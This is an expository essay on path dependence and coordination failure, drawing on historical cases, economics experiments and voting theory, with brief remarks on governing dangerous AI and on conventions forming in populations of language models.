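Political institutions are harder to replace because people organise their lives around them. Douglass North extended Arthur's argument to institutions in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990). A legal system is expensive to set up, people learn how to work within it, and their plans depend on others following the same rules. It also produces organisations that are good at profiting from those rules and so have a strong incentive to spend money defending them.

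Some of this stability is useful. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argues that shared experience gives people consistent expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone directing them. He also compares an organisation's internal codes and channels of communication to durable equipment. A government that abolishes a bad institution overnight may destroy both the shared expectations and the communication system before people have replacements.

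In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), Paul Pierson argues that politics is even more prone to path dependence than markets. A bad company usually loses customers, but a bad ministry may have no competitors, and voters often can't tell which policy caused their problems. Politicians may leave office long before a slow reform brings benefits. People who design institutions also often deliberately make them hard to change, so that their opponents can't undo their work.

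Pierson's research on pensions shows how a policy creates its own defenders. In a pay-as-you-go system, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Suppose this costs workers 15% of their wages, and the government wants everyone to save for their own retirement instead. One generation then has to pay twice, giving 15% to current pensioners and saving perhaps as much for itself. In the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher's government cut back Britain's earnings-related state pension, which was less than ten years old, and moved many workers into private schemes. Ronald Reagan's administration had much less freedom to change Social Security, because tens of millions of Americans already relied on it.

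Delay can therefore raise a reform's losses above its gains. Suppose abolishing a rule would be worth 100 to the public. Soon after the rule's introduction, its beneficiaries would lose only 20, and the public could easily compensate them. Thirty years later, when careers and towns depend on the rule, the beneficiaries might lose 120. No deal could then leave everyone better off, even if all promises were binding.

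Good intentions would help with the early reform, because those who benefit from the old rule could trust the public to compensate them. But even people who weighed every gain and loss equally would reject the late one, unless they found a way to reduce the losses, such as keeping the old rule for existing beneficiaries and applying a new one to everybody else. That takes longer, and it works only if later governments stick to the plan.

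### Roman towns and bombed cities

The fall of the Western Roman Empire is an unusual test of how long a bad choice can last, because it ended town life for a time in Britain but not in France. *Resetting the Urban Network* (Michaels and Rauch, 2018) compares where the two countries' towns stood after they recovered. If geography alone determined the best sites, towns in both countries should have ended up in equally good places.

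In the Middle Ages, French towns were more likely than British towns to be on Roman sites, and many had no access to the coast or navigable rivers, which by then mattered a great deal for trade. The blog post *Stickiness of cities* (2017) quotes figures from a discussion of research on these towns. Sixteen of France's twenty largest cities are still on or near Roman sites, compared with two of Britain's. In 1700, 87% of Britain's town dwellers lived in places with access to the sea, against 56% of France's.

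Britain is an island, so it has more coastal towns, and a simple comparison of the two countries could mislead. But the study also finds that within each country, towns without coastal access grew more slowly between 1200 and 1800, which suggests that many French towns really were in the wrong place. In their *Online Appendix for Resetting the Urban Network* (2016), Michaels and Rauch model how a historical accident can trap a town in a poor location. A merchant who moved to an empty stretch of coast would have had nobody to trade with, even with a harbour.

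People could still reduce the damage. In both countries, they spent huge sums on canals to bring water transport to towns that lacked it. The canals were progress, although better-placed towns would never have needed them. David calls such efforts "path-constrained melioration", because people improve their situation within limits set by earlier choices.

American air raids in the Second World War destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Donald Davis and David Weinstein used differences in the damage to test whether temporary losses changed the cities' later growth. The typical city regained its former size relative to the others within about fifteen years, and even Hiroshima had returned to its earlier growth path by about 1975. These recoveries suggest that the cities' sizes did not depend mainly on momentum, since the worst-hit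 cities would then have stayed behind.

One explanation is that harbours, plains and rivers determine where cities grow, in which case history matters little. Another is that the bombs left much of that history intact. Survivors still owned their land, knew where the streets had been and expected their neighbours to return, which gave them good reason to return themselves. The French towns are evidence that geography is not the whole explanation. In Britain, by contrast, town life disappeared for so long that people no longer expected each other to return to the old sites.

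Physical destruction is not enough to free a society from its past. Japan lost its buildings and rebuilt the same pattern of cities, which should discourage anyone who hopes that a catastrophe will clear the way for a better society. Destruction is also not always necessary, since the American railways escaped a bad standard without it.

### Legacies that seem to last for centuries

Some economists claim that institutions can hold a society back long after being abolished. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell studied the mita, a system under which the Spanish forced villages to send men to work in the mines between 1573 and 1812. She compared districts just inside the system's boundary with those just outside it. Almost two centuries after the mita ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25% less, and their districts had worse roads.

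Attitudes may last even longer. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns whose inhabitants had attacked Jews during the Black Death also had more antisemitic violence in the 1920s, six centuries later. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, so how strongly these attitudes persisted depended on what happened in between.

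Morgan Kelly questioned much of this research in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Nearby places tend to be alike in many ways, so a study of a hundred districts may contain far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the districts form five regions, and two unrelated yes-or-no traits are each uniform within a region. There is then a 1 in 16 chance that the traits line up perfectly, either matching in every district or differing in every one. If all hundred districts were independent, the chance would be practically zero. A researcher who wrongly assumed independence would mistake a fairly ordinary coincidence for overwhelming evidence that the traits are related.

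Kelly re-examined 27 studies from leading journals. In most of them, he could replace the historical explanation with randomly generated values that were similar in neighbouring places, and these often fitted the modern data better than the real history. Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson supported the concern in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (2024), showing that strong similarity between neighbours can produce false results even with the standard corrections. They also developed tests to detect the problem. Voth defends the field in *Persistence: Myth and Mystery* (2021). Kelly's results mean that a strong correlation on a map is weak evidence by itself, though they don't prove that any particular legacy is imaginary. Studies that compare close neighbours and trace how an effect was passed on, as Dell tries to do, deserve more confidence.

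Societies may have plenty of room to improve even when past choices still affect them. If incomes in the former mining districts are 25% below their neighbours' and grow by 2% a year, they will reach the neighbours' present level in about fifteen years, although the gap will remain if the neighbours grow equally fast. Recent choices can also outweigh a very long shared past, as they did in North and South Korea. Few institutions have been impossible to escape so far, but past experience may be a poor guide if future technology gives rulers new ways to prevent change.

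In *Reflections on Path Dependence and Irreversibility* (2011), the philosopher Eric Desjardins draws on evolutionary biology to argue that path dependence does not imply irreversibility. Southern railways had a 5-foot gauge because of their history, but they later abandoned it. An outcome can also be irreversible without being path dependent. By David's definition, a system with only one absorbing state, meaning a state it cannot leave, is not path dependent, because it ends up there whatever happens along the way. For example, if every possible history ended in human extinction, that outcome would be irreversible but would not depend on the order of events.

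## Do groups stuck in a bad outcome recover when they are helped to coordinate?

Nobody can rerun history to check whether the southern railways would have changed their gauge without a cartel, but experimenters can put dozens of similar groups into the same bad position and help only some of them. The help often works, but a sizeable minority of groups stay stuck, even though everyone in them would gain from moving.

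### Why large groups slide to the bottom

Economists mostly study this with the minimum-effort game, a stag hunt with more players and more choices. Each player secretly picks a whole number from 1 to 7, and everyone's earnings depend on the lowest number anyone picked. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used a version in which a player who picks *c* when the group's lowest number is *m* earns, in dollars,

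0.20 + 0.20*m* − 0.10*c*.

If everyone picks 7, each earns $0.90, and if everyone picks 1, each earns $0.30. Someone who picks 7 while another player picks 1 loses $0.30. Any of the seven numbers is an equilibrium if everyone picks it, because a player who switches alone earns less. So nobody gains by cheating, and the only problem is doubt about what the others will pick. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are in a similar position if one careless laboratory can start an epidemic.

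John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran the first experiments with this game in 1990. In all seven of their groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest number was 1 in every round after the third. By the tenth round, 72% of players were picking 1. But when the same two people kept playing together, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7. Weber combined results from several experiments and showed that success quickly disappears as groups get larger.

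| Players in group | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 in round five | Lowest number was 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Moving up by one costs a player 10 cents and earns 20 if everyone else is already at least that high. For the move to be worthwhile, a player in a pair therefore has to be 50% sure that the other person will be that high, while a player in a group of sixteen has to be about 95% sure of each of the other fifteen. One cautious player is enough to lower the minimum, and the others then move down to meet it. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, also attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty about each other, and argues that they adapt to what they see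 rather than reasoning their way to an equilibrium.

As in the stag hunt, players who share a goal need less confidence in each other, but they can still fail. In a group of twelve who all want the highest possible total, each needs to be about 75% sure of each of the others, instead of 94%. A group whose minimum has stayed at 1 for several rounds may not have even that much confidence.

Some economists have concluded from later work that coordination failure is the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. Weber wanted to explain how some large companies and communities work well when large groups in the laboratory nearly always failed to coordinate.

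### Starting small

Weber's explanation is that few large groups start out large. For comparison, he ran five groups that began with twelve people, and the lowest number fell to 1 in all of them. In his other sessions, two people began playing and the rest joined later, nearly always one at a time, until all twelve were playing. Everyone knew the schedule from the start. In nine of these sessions, newcomers saw all the earlier results before joining, and everyone knew this too.

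Three of the nine groups kept a lowest number of 7 as they grew to twelve players, which no group that started large had managed. Two more reached twelve players with lowest numbers of 5 and 3, and the other four ended up at 1. If each session counts as one observation, a difference this large between the grown groups and the comparison groups would occur by chance almost one time in ten, so the evidence is suggestive rather than strong.

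Starting small was not enough by itself. In three further sessions, the newcomers waited in another room and didn't know how the group had done, and all three groups had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight players. Newcomers need to know the group's record, and existing members need to know that the newcomers know it.

Groups can also grow too fast. In another experiment, Weber let four subjects each decide when to add people to a group. All four added people too quickly at first, and the lowest number chosen fell. Two of them started again more slowly and reached twelve players with lowest numbers of 6 and 7. In one session, players noticed that the lowest number fell by one when somebody joined, and some began lowering their choices before the next person joined.

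A manager may not be necessary if people can choose their own groups. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave groups and let groups merge, in a version of the game where larger groups could earn more. Large, efficient groups came to dominate most of the communities. They grew from small groups whose members always made the maximum effort and didn't panic when somebody briefly made less effort.

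The European Union grew somewhat like this. It began with six members, and countries that want to join must first adopt its existing rules. An agreement on a dangerous technology could start the same way, but the comparison has a serious weakness, because people waiting to join Weber's groups couldn't affect the players' earnings, and players in the later experiment could leave a bad group. If any country with the technology can cause a global disaster, the group is already at full size, whether or not everyone has signed. Weber says his results offer no cure for a large group that is already stuck.

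### Getting out again

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, deliberately got groups stuck and then tried to rescue them. Four students played the employees of a firm. Each chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours, and the one who chose the fewest hours determined the firm's output. An employee who worked hard for *E* hours, when the lowest choice in the firm was *M*, earned

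200 + *B* × *M* − 5*E*

units, where *B* was a bonus rate and 500 units were worth one dollar or one euro.

The bonus rate was 6 for the first ten rounds. At that rate, working ten more hours cost an employee 50 units and earned 60 if the other three did the same, so an employee had to be 94% sure that each of them would for the extra hours to be worthwhile. By the tenth round, the lowest hours worked by any employee were zero in 45 of the 58 firms. The bonus rate then rose to 8, 10 or 14 for most firms. Of the 38 firms at zero that got an increase, 15 had all four employees working 40 hours ten rounds later, 12 had improved less and 11 were still at zero. Firms whose rate stayed at 6 didn't improve.

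Across the firms that got an increase, average effort tripled immediately, from about 8 hours to 24 in one round. But each firm's output depended on its least active employee, and over the next few rounds either the cautious employees raised their effort to match the bold ones or the bold ones cut back. Firms did best when several employees raised their effort by a large amount at the same time.

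A bigger bonus didn't work better. Only 7 of the 24 stuck firms that got a rate of 14 recovered fully, compared with 8 of the 14 that got one of the smaller increases. This is surprising because a rate of 14 should have made the move much less risky. An employee needed to be only 71% sure that each colleague would move too, compared with 85% at a rate of 8. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase worked mainly as a signal that it was time to move.

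If so, the bonus might not have to be permanent. Ten firms had their bonus rate cut from 14 back to 6 for the last ten rounds, and eight of them had a minimum above zero before the cut. Of those eight, four fell to a lower level, two fell but recovered, and two stayed at the same level. Temporary help can therefore produce a lasting improvement, but in this small sample it did so for only four of the eight firms.

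Firms that had spent twenty rounds in failure instead of ten responded slightly less well, because the employees who moved first gave up sooner when nobody followed. Even twenty rounds of failure is mild compared with distrust between countries, which can last for generations. A student playing an employee who went from 0 to 40 hours alone also lost only 40 cents and could try again, whereas a government that disarms alone may not get a second attempt.

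In their next experiment, reported in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper (2005) put a fifth student in charge of most firms and a computer in charge of a few others. The student managers took over after ten rounds, when 77 of the 86 firms were at zero. They could change the bonus rate every round, and they earned more when their employees worked harder. Some could also send written messages to all their employees, and in some firms the employees could write back. The table shows the average minimum effort in the firms with human managers over the remaining rounds, on the scale from 0 to 40.

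| | Cleveland | Barcelona | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 5.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Manager writes to employees | 15.4 | 4.9 | 12.7 |
| Employees can also reply | 28.0 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

Bonuses alone achieved very little here, although managers set an average rate of about 9, similar to the rates that had helped many firms recover in the earlier experiment. One likely reason is that employees in the earlier experiment could see each colleague's effort, while here they saw only the minimum effort, so nobody could lead by example. This is a good reason for treaty bodies to publish what each member is doing, not just whether the treaty as a whole is on track.

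Messages could partly replace this information. When managers asked for more effort, their profit in that round rose by about a third on average, while a one-unit increase in the bonus rate reduced it slightly. The best messages asked for a specific number of hours, explained that everyone would gain and told employees that they were being paid well. Employees' replies helped mainly by giving the manager advice.

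Even the firms with two-way messages averaged only half the maximum effort, and one-way messages made hardly any difference in Barcelona, where managers wrote different kinds of messages. Some conditions had only six or seven firms, so the gap between the cities may not be typical. Clearly, though, being able to communicate doesn't guarantee recovery. Whether employees really were well paid also didn't matter, as long as the manager said they were. Someone who can talk to everyone at once can therefore change a group's behavior by misleading it as well as by informing it.

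### A danger nobody can locate

Fear of a shared catastrophe can make cooperation much easier. Suppose ten countries can each contribute up to 20 points to prevent a catastrophe, and each will lose 50 points unless contributions total at least 150. If every country contributes 15, none gains by contributing less, because it would save at most 15 points and lose 50. Every country contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, but the countries can avoid it by agreeing on a plan.

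Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. Each unit above 100 reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 0.5 to each country and 5 to all ten together. They would do best to contribute 200 in total. But a country that pays 1 for a unit gets only 0.5 back, so each prefers to contribute less, whatever it has promised. Once the total falls below 100, catastrophe is certain and the remaining contributions are wasted, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

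Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea with groups of ten people. Players were almost certain to cooperate when they knew the threshold for catastrophe, even if they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg say this explains why governments agree on a goal for avoiding dangerous climate change and then act as if they were unaware of the danger.

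Other experiments had similar results. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015), every group succeeded when it knew the exact threshold. Uncertainty generally led to worse outcomes, especially when players didn't know how likely the different thresholds were. Groups coped better if their members showed early on that they were willing to contribute a fair share.

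Countries can still cooperate when they are slightly uncertain about the threshold. In the ten-country example, if the threshold lies somewhere in a range *W* units wide, each unit of effort within that range is worth 50/*W* to the country that contributes it. This exceeds the cost of 1 if the range is narrower than 50, so countries can cooperate if they know the threshold is between 130 and 170, but not if it might be anywhere from 120 to 180. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a dividing line of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found strong support for it in the laboratory.

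Barrett is pessimistic about getting to the right side of that line. He told the news organisation Climate Central that the uncertainty would have to be close to zero, which he thinks climate science can never achieve. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012), a theoretical paper, also finds that an uncertain threshold typically causes coordination to collapse. But countries can tolerate more uncertainty when they stand to lose more. If the catastrophe in the example cost each country 500 instead of 50, a unit of effort would be worth 5 to the country making it, even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Self-interested countries might therefore cooperate against a danger to their survival, provided they believed it was real, when they wouldn't against a moderate one.

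A new technology usually involves a lot of this uncertainty. Governments might agree that an AI system above some level of ability would be disastrous without better safeguards, but have no idea whether developers will reach that level in the next model or in ten years. Each government can then tell itself that one more step is probably safe. Narrowing down where the danger begins could do more for cooperation than estimating the damage more precisely. Governments could also agree on an official limit, but they would still have a reason to cheat if they weren't sure that exceeding it would be disastrous.

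Caring about other countries' losses would help more here than in many other games. Countries that counted everyone's losses equally would value each unit contributed at 5 and contribute everything they could. Even countries that gave others' losses one ninth the weight of their own would break even, since 0.5 × (1 + 9 × 1/9) = 1. But these returns depend on the total being above 100, so even impartial countries can get stuck contributing nothing if they don't expect it to be.

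### How large a minority can change a convention?

Sometimes a group can leave an established equilibrium without everyone switching at once. Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues studied this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), using ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, people in random pairs each suggested a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people told to keep using a different one.

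These activists made up about 15% to 35% of a group. They failed to replace the established name when they were below about 25% of the group and succeeded above that share. In one case, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

A small increase can matter this much because people judge a convention by the partners they happen to meet. Someone might change names only after more than half of their last twelve partners have used the new name. If activists make up 15% of the group, this happens by chance in about one in 1,500 sets of twelve partners, rising to about one in 70 at 25% and one in 12 at 35%. Each person who changes then makes it more likely that others will too.

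The 25% figure won't apply to every kind of coordination. If a quarter of the players in a twelve-person minimum-effort game always picked 7, each of the others would still need to be about 92% sure that every remaining player would pick 7 before doing so themselves, compared with 94% without the activists. A committed minority can spread a new name because each pair that uses it benefits at once, but it can't make a safety rule work in the same way if one careless member can still cause a disaster.

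Populations of AI systems can behave similarly. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) had language models play a naming game in groups of two dozen or more. Each model remembered only its own recent rounds, but the groups still settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others even when individual models showed no preference for them, so testing one model at a time would not have revealed the bias. Committed minorities could overturn a convention, but the size needed varied greatly with the model and the names involved. Developers have since replaced the models used, such as Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with far more capable ones, so the exact numbers may be out of date.

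Neither naming experiment can show whether groups tend to move towards better conventions, because no name was better than another. A committed minority could presumably overturn a good convention as well as a bad one. The minimum-effort games did have a best outcome, but the players could see it in a payoff table. Governments deciding how to use a new technology have no such table. They have to work out which outcome is best before anyone can persuade them all to pursue it, and a group that quickly follows a persuasive leader may settle on the wrong answer before anyone has checked it.

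## Must things get worse before they get better?

In the minimum-effort game, all the players are better off whenever they raise their effort together. Real reforms may not work this way. People can agree on a better arrangement and trust each other completely, yet still find that every step towards it makes things worse at first.

### When half a reform does harm

Suppose a single company makes a chemical and can sell *Q* tonnes at a price of 10 − *Q*. Each tonne costs 2 to make and does 3 of damage to people living nearby. The best output for society is 5 tonnes, where the last tonne is worth 5 to its buyer and costs 5 in production and damage. The company makes only 4 because that maximizes its profit. If the government breaks up the monopoly, competition lowers the price to 2 and raises output to 8 tonnes. The extra 4 tonnes are worth 8 more than they cost to make, but they do 12 of damage,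 so the net benefit to society falls from 12 to 8. Competition usually helps, but here it removes the high price that was limiting pollution.

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster stated the general principle in 1956 and called it the theory of the second best. An ideal economy meets many conditions at once. For example, prices equal costs, and polluters pay for the damage they do. If a government can't meet one of these conditions, moving closer to the others may do harm.

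Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, summarises an example from the original paper. A small country makes one good and imports two others, and it can't remove the tariff on the second import. The best tariff on the first import depends on how that import relates to the other two goods. If people use it together with the home-made good, it should carry a higher tariff than the second import. If they use it together with the second import, the government should subsidise it. If it is a substitute for both other goods, its tariff should be above zero but lower than the second import's.

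The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that a government that doesn't know which way to depart from the textbook rule should follow it. He reasoned that each further departure usually does more damage than the last, so a wrong guess would do more harm than a right one would do good. Lipsey replies that the damage doesn't always grow like this. He would still presume that a departure from competition is undesirable unless someone makes a persuasive case for it, and he would judge each reform in its own setting.

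### Small hills and distant mountains

The philosopher Gerald Gaus found a similar problem in the pursuit of a just society. *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) treats possible societies as points on a landscape, where higher points are more just and neighbouring points have similar institutions. If the landscape is smooth, it has a single peak, and anyone who keeps climbing will reach it. A rugged landscape has many peaks, so a society can get stuck on a low one, where any small change to its institutions would make it less just.

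Gaus borrows the mathematics from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, whose model has *N* features that each interact with *K* others. If *K* is zero, a reform adds the same amount to the total whatever the other institutions are, and the landscape is smooth. If every feature interacts with every other, changing one can make the total much higher or lower.

Gaus (2018) discusses an example by the social scientist Scott Page, in which a society runs each of ten areas of life by a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote. That makes 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, possible societies, each with twenty neighbours that differ from it in one area. If the interactions between areas are so strong that neighbours' scores are unrelated, a society has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring higher than all its neighbours, so there would be about 2,800 such peaks, only one of them the highest. Interactions between real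 institutions are presumably weaker than this, but even much weaker interactions can produce several peaks.

In a smaller example with four areas, Gaus gives the present society a score of 50. A bureaucracy supplies its public goods, and markets do everything else. In the ideal society, which scores 100, people vote on public goods, incomes and jobs. Letting people in the present society vote on public goods alone would bring its institutions closer to the ideal, but its score might fall to 40 if the rich came to control the votes. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes might raise the score to 60 but move the institutions further from the ideal. Gaus calls having to choose between a higher score and a step towards the ideal "The Choice", and thinks it is almost certain to arise when many institutions interact.

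The score of 100 is also the least reliable figure in the example, because people know less about a society the more it differs from their own. Gaus expects that anyone who got close to the ideal would drastically revise their opinion of it. An essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, therefore describes the pursuit of perfect justice as a risky bet that does clear and immediate moral harm for benefits that may never come.

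This is a good argument against making large sacrifices for a detailed blueprint. It is a weaker argument against having any long-term aims, because many reforms both help now and bring the ideal closer. The example also assumes that the climber changes one institution at a time, but a society that can coordinate may be able to change several together.

### Taking both steps together

Suppose a country is considering two reforms, A and B, which have these values.

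| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 5 | 4 |
| With A | 3 | 9 |

If people make one change at a time and accept only improvements, they will stay at 5, even if they all share the same goal. If they can make both reforms at the same time, they go straight to 9 without passing through 3 or 4. The chemical company is similar. A pollution tax of 3 per tonne alone would cut the net benefit from 12 to 9.4, because the monopoly would make only 2.5 tonnes. The tax and competition together would raise it to 12.5.

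The double step is riskier if nobody has ever seen the two reforms working together. Suppose the combination is worth 9 with probability *p* and otherwise only 1. It beats staying put if

9*p* + (1 − *p*) > 5,

so its success has to be more likely than not.

That assumes nobody can go back. Suppose instead that the country can return to 5 after one bad year, and that it cares about the next ten years. Staying put is worth 50 in total. The double step is worth 90 if it succeeds and 1 + 45 = 46 if it fails, so it is worth trying if

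90*p* + 46(1 − *p*) > 50,

which needs only *p* > 1/11. Being able to undo a change therefore lowers the necessary chance of success from 50% to about 9%. Coordination can get people across a gap, but whether they should jump depends heavily on whether they could jump back.

### Voters in the valley

Some changes take years however well people organise them. A country that replaces central planning with markets has to close factories before new firms can employ the workers. The political scientist Adam Przeworski called the period in between the valley of transition. In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright described a similar "transition trough" between capitalism and socialism. He argued that even if most people would eventually be better off, an elected government might lose its support before then.

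Suppose a reform cuts average income from 100 to 80 for four years and then raises it to 120. By the end of the eighth year, people have made up their losses, and everything after that is a gain. But if there is an election at the end of the fourth year, they vote when they are 80 worse off in total. They would keep the reform if they knew it was about to work, but a reform that is about to work can look exactly like one that never will. Good intentions don't remove the danger that voters will abandon it too early, because an opposition party may sincerely promise to bring back the old system.

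The collapse of communism tested these fears on a large scale. Incomes fell sharply across eastern Europe just as its governments were introducing free elections. *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions* (Slantchev 2005) used data from 25 former communist countries to compare two explanations of why reforms stall. Przeworski's explanation is that the people who lose in the short run vote the reformers out. Joel Hellman argued that the early winners are the greater threat, because half-finished reforms can be very profitable for them and they want reform to stop there. For example, a factory manager could buy oil at the old controlled price and sell it abroad at the world price.

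If the losers from reform are the danger to it, reformers need protection from voters, but if the winners are, voters may be the best protection against them. Slantchev measured the progress of reform by inflation and economic growth. When unemployment was low, democracies did better than other governments. When it was high, they did as well as the others on short-term reforms and better on long-term ones. He concludes that the losers did not endanger reform.

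Other evidence supports this. Duch (1995), in *Economic Chaos and the Fragility of Democratic Transition in Former Communist Regimes*, found that economic chaos was unlikely to make citizens abandon democracy and capitalism. Eurozine's *After democratic transition* notes that nobody seriously tried to restore one-party rule in east-central Europe, despite the economic shock. Voters did punish governments, electing successors to the communist parties in Poland in 1993 and Hungary in 1994, but these parties kept the market economy.

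This is encouraging, although growth and low inflation depend on many things besides reform, and countries near western Europe had advantages that could have helped both their democracies and their economies. The prospect of joining the European Union also gave them a fairly clear idea of what to expect after the hardships of reform. Slantchev did not directly measure the early winners' influence either, so his results are stronger evidence against Przeworski's explanation than for Hellman's.

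It is also unclear whether faster reform makes the initial decline smaller. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues for fast and extensive reform in its review of 25 years of reform, and central Europe and the Baltic states did move ahead and stay ahead. But many of the slower countries also had weaker governments, which would have struggled with reform at any speed.

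### Why people refuse a gain

A reform can fail in a vote even if there is no valley and most people would gain at once. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, explain this with an example that works as follows. In a country of 100 people, opening up to trade would give 60 of them $200 each and cost the other 40 $200 each, for a total gain of $4,000. Forty people already work in exporting industries and know they will gain. The other 60 know only that 20 of them will find better jobs and 40 will lose out. Each of those 60 can therefore expect

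(20 × $200 − 40 × $200) / 60 = −$67.

They defeat the reform by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have been glad of it afterwards. Nobody has made a mistake or is unusually afraid of risk.

Uncertainty can also help a bad reform to pass. Suppose 30 people would gain $300 and 70 would lose $67, but only 10 of the winners know who they are. The other 90 can each expect to gain about $15, so the reform passes unanimously. Once people know whether they gained or lost, the 70 losers will vote to repeal it. Rejecting the good reform isn't corrected in the same way, because nobody finds out how they would have done under it. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty about who will lose creates a bias towards the status quo.

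*Resistance to Reform* cites trade reforms in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey that authoritarian governments imposed against the wishes of business, which later defended them. These examples don't make a case for autocracy, since authoritarian rulers can also impose disastrous reforms. A 2004 comment with the same title points out that uncertainty can also make reform easier to sustain, because once a reform is in place, people move into the industries that benefit and then vote to keep it.

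A little concern for others would remove the obstacle. In the first example, the uncertain voter expects the other 99 people to gain about $4,067 in total. That voter would support the reform if they gave each of those people only about one sixtieth of the weight they give themselves. This assumes voters believe the figures, and convincing them may be harder than getting them to care about others.

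Self-interested people could also agree if the winners compensated the losers. Suppose each of the 60 winners pays $150 into a fund, which then gives $225 to each of the 40 losers. Each winner keeps $50 and each loser comes out $25 ahead, so the reform becomes a Pareto improvement, and nobody needs to know in advance which group they will be in. But the commitment problem remains, because once the reform has passed, the winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying.

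The 40 people who are certain to gain could avoid this by each paying $110 before the vote. The other 60 would then get about $73 each, which is more than their expected loss of $67. They might accept that gamble beforehand, but the 40 of those 60 who turn out to lose would still end up $127 worse off.

Organising compensation also costs money. The losers in this example need $8,000 and the winners have only $12,000 to give, so the scheme can't work if taxes and administration waste more than a third of the money. Larger gains would help, as in Drexler's case for abundance. Some losses are hard to compensate with money, such as the end of a trade that gave a town its identity. People may also object to compensation on moral grounds. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament voted £20 million for the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved.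 The payment made abolition easier to pass, but few people today would say the owners deserved it.

### Agreeing at every step and ending up lower

A path can also make things worse even if a majority accepts every step. Suppose three groups each receive 40 from a common fund. An official decides what the groups vote on and keeps whatever they give up.

| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Official | In favour |
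|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | |
| First | 50 | 50 | 0 | 20 | A and B |
| Second | 60 | 0 | 10 | 50 | A and C |
| Third | 0 | 10 | 20 | 90 | B and C |

Two of the three groups gain from each change, yet after three votes all of them are poorer than when they started.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when a decision involves two or more issues, a series of majority votes can almost always lead from any policy to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he extended the result to a much wider range of preferences and noted that an agenda can even lead to policies that are worse for everyone. This depends on voters disagreeing, because if they all ranked the options the same way, no series of majority votes could lead them to one they liked less.

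In practice, the person who sets the agenda usually has much less freedom than this suggests, partly because voters may look ahead. If the three groups see the whole list of proposals in advance, A and B will accept the first and refuse the second, because they know the third would follow. The result is unfair to C, but the official gets only 20.

Voters are also much easier to lead towards the centre of opinion than away from it. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, place each voter's favourite policy on a map and assume that voters prefer whatever is closer to it. Many lines across the map have no more than half the voters on either side. The smallest circle that touches all such lines, called the yolk, marks the centre of opinion. A single vote can move policy away from this centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. If the radius is 1,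 moving policy from the centre to a point 20 units away takes at least ten votes, and the route has to swing back and forth across the map.

Common voting rules restrict the agenda-setter further. If no proposal may differ from current policy by more than 6 units, a vote taken 10 units from the centre can move policy outwards by only about 0.6. Many parliaments also hold their last vote between the amended proposal and the status quo, so a change passes only if a majority prefers it to what they already had. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small when there are many voters, which is less reassuring for a negotiation among a few great powers.

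In a more recent model, from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), the setter regains some of this power by choosing each proposal after seeing the last result, instead of announcing a list. One example has three voters and four policies, with Z as the status quo.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
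| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |
| Agenda-setter | W | X | Y | Z |

Starting from Z, the setter can hold three votes and proposes Y, then X, then W. All the voters prefer Z to W and foresee the outcome. But if they reject Y in the first vote, the setter can use the remaining two to move from Z to Y and then to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept Y, and the process ends at W. The voters could avoid this by promising one another to reject every proposal, but in the last vote, voters 2 and 3 would both gain by breaking that promise and accepting Y.

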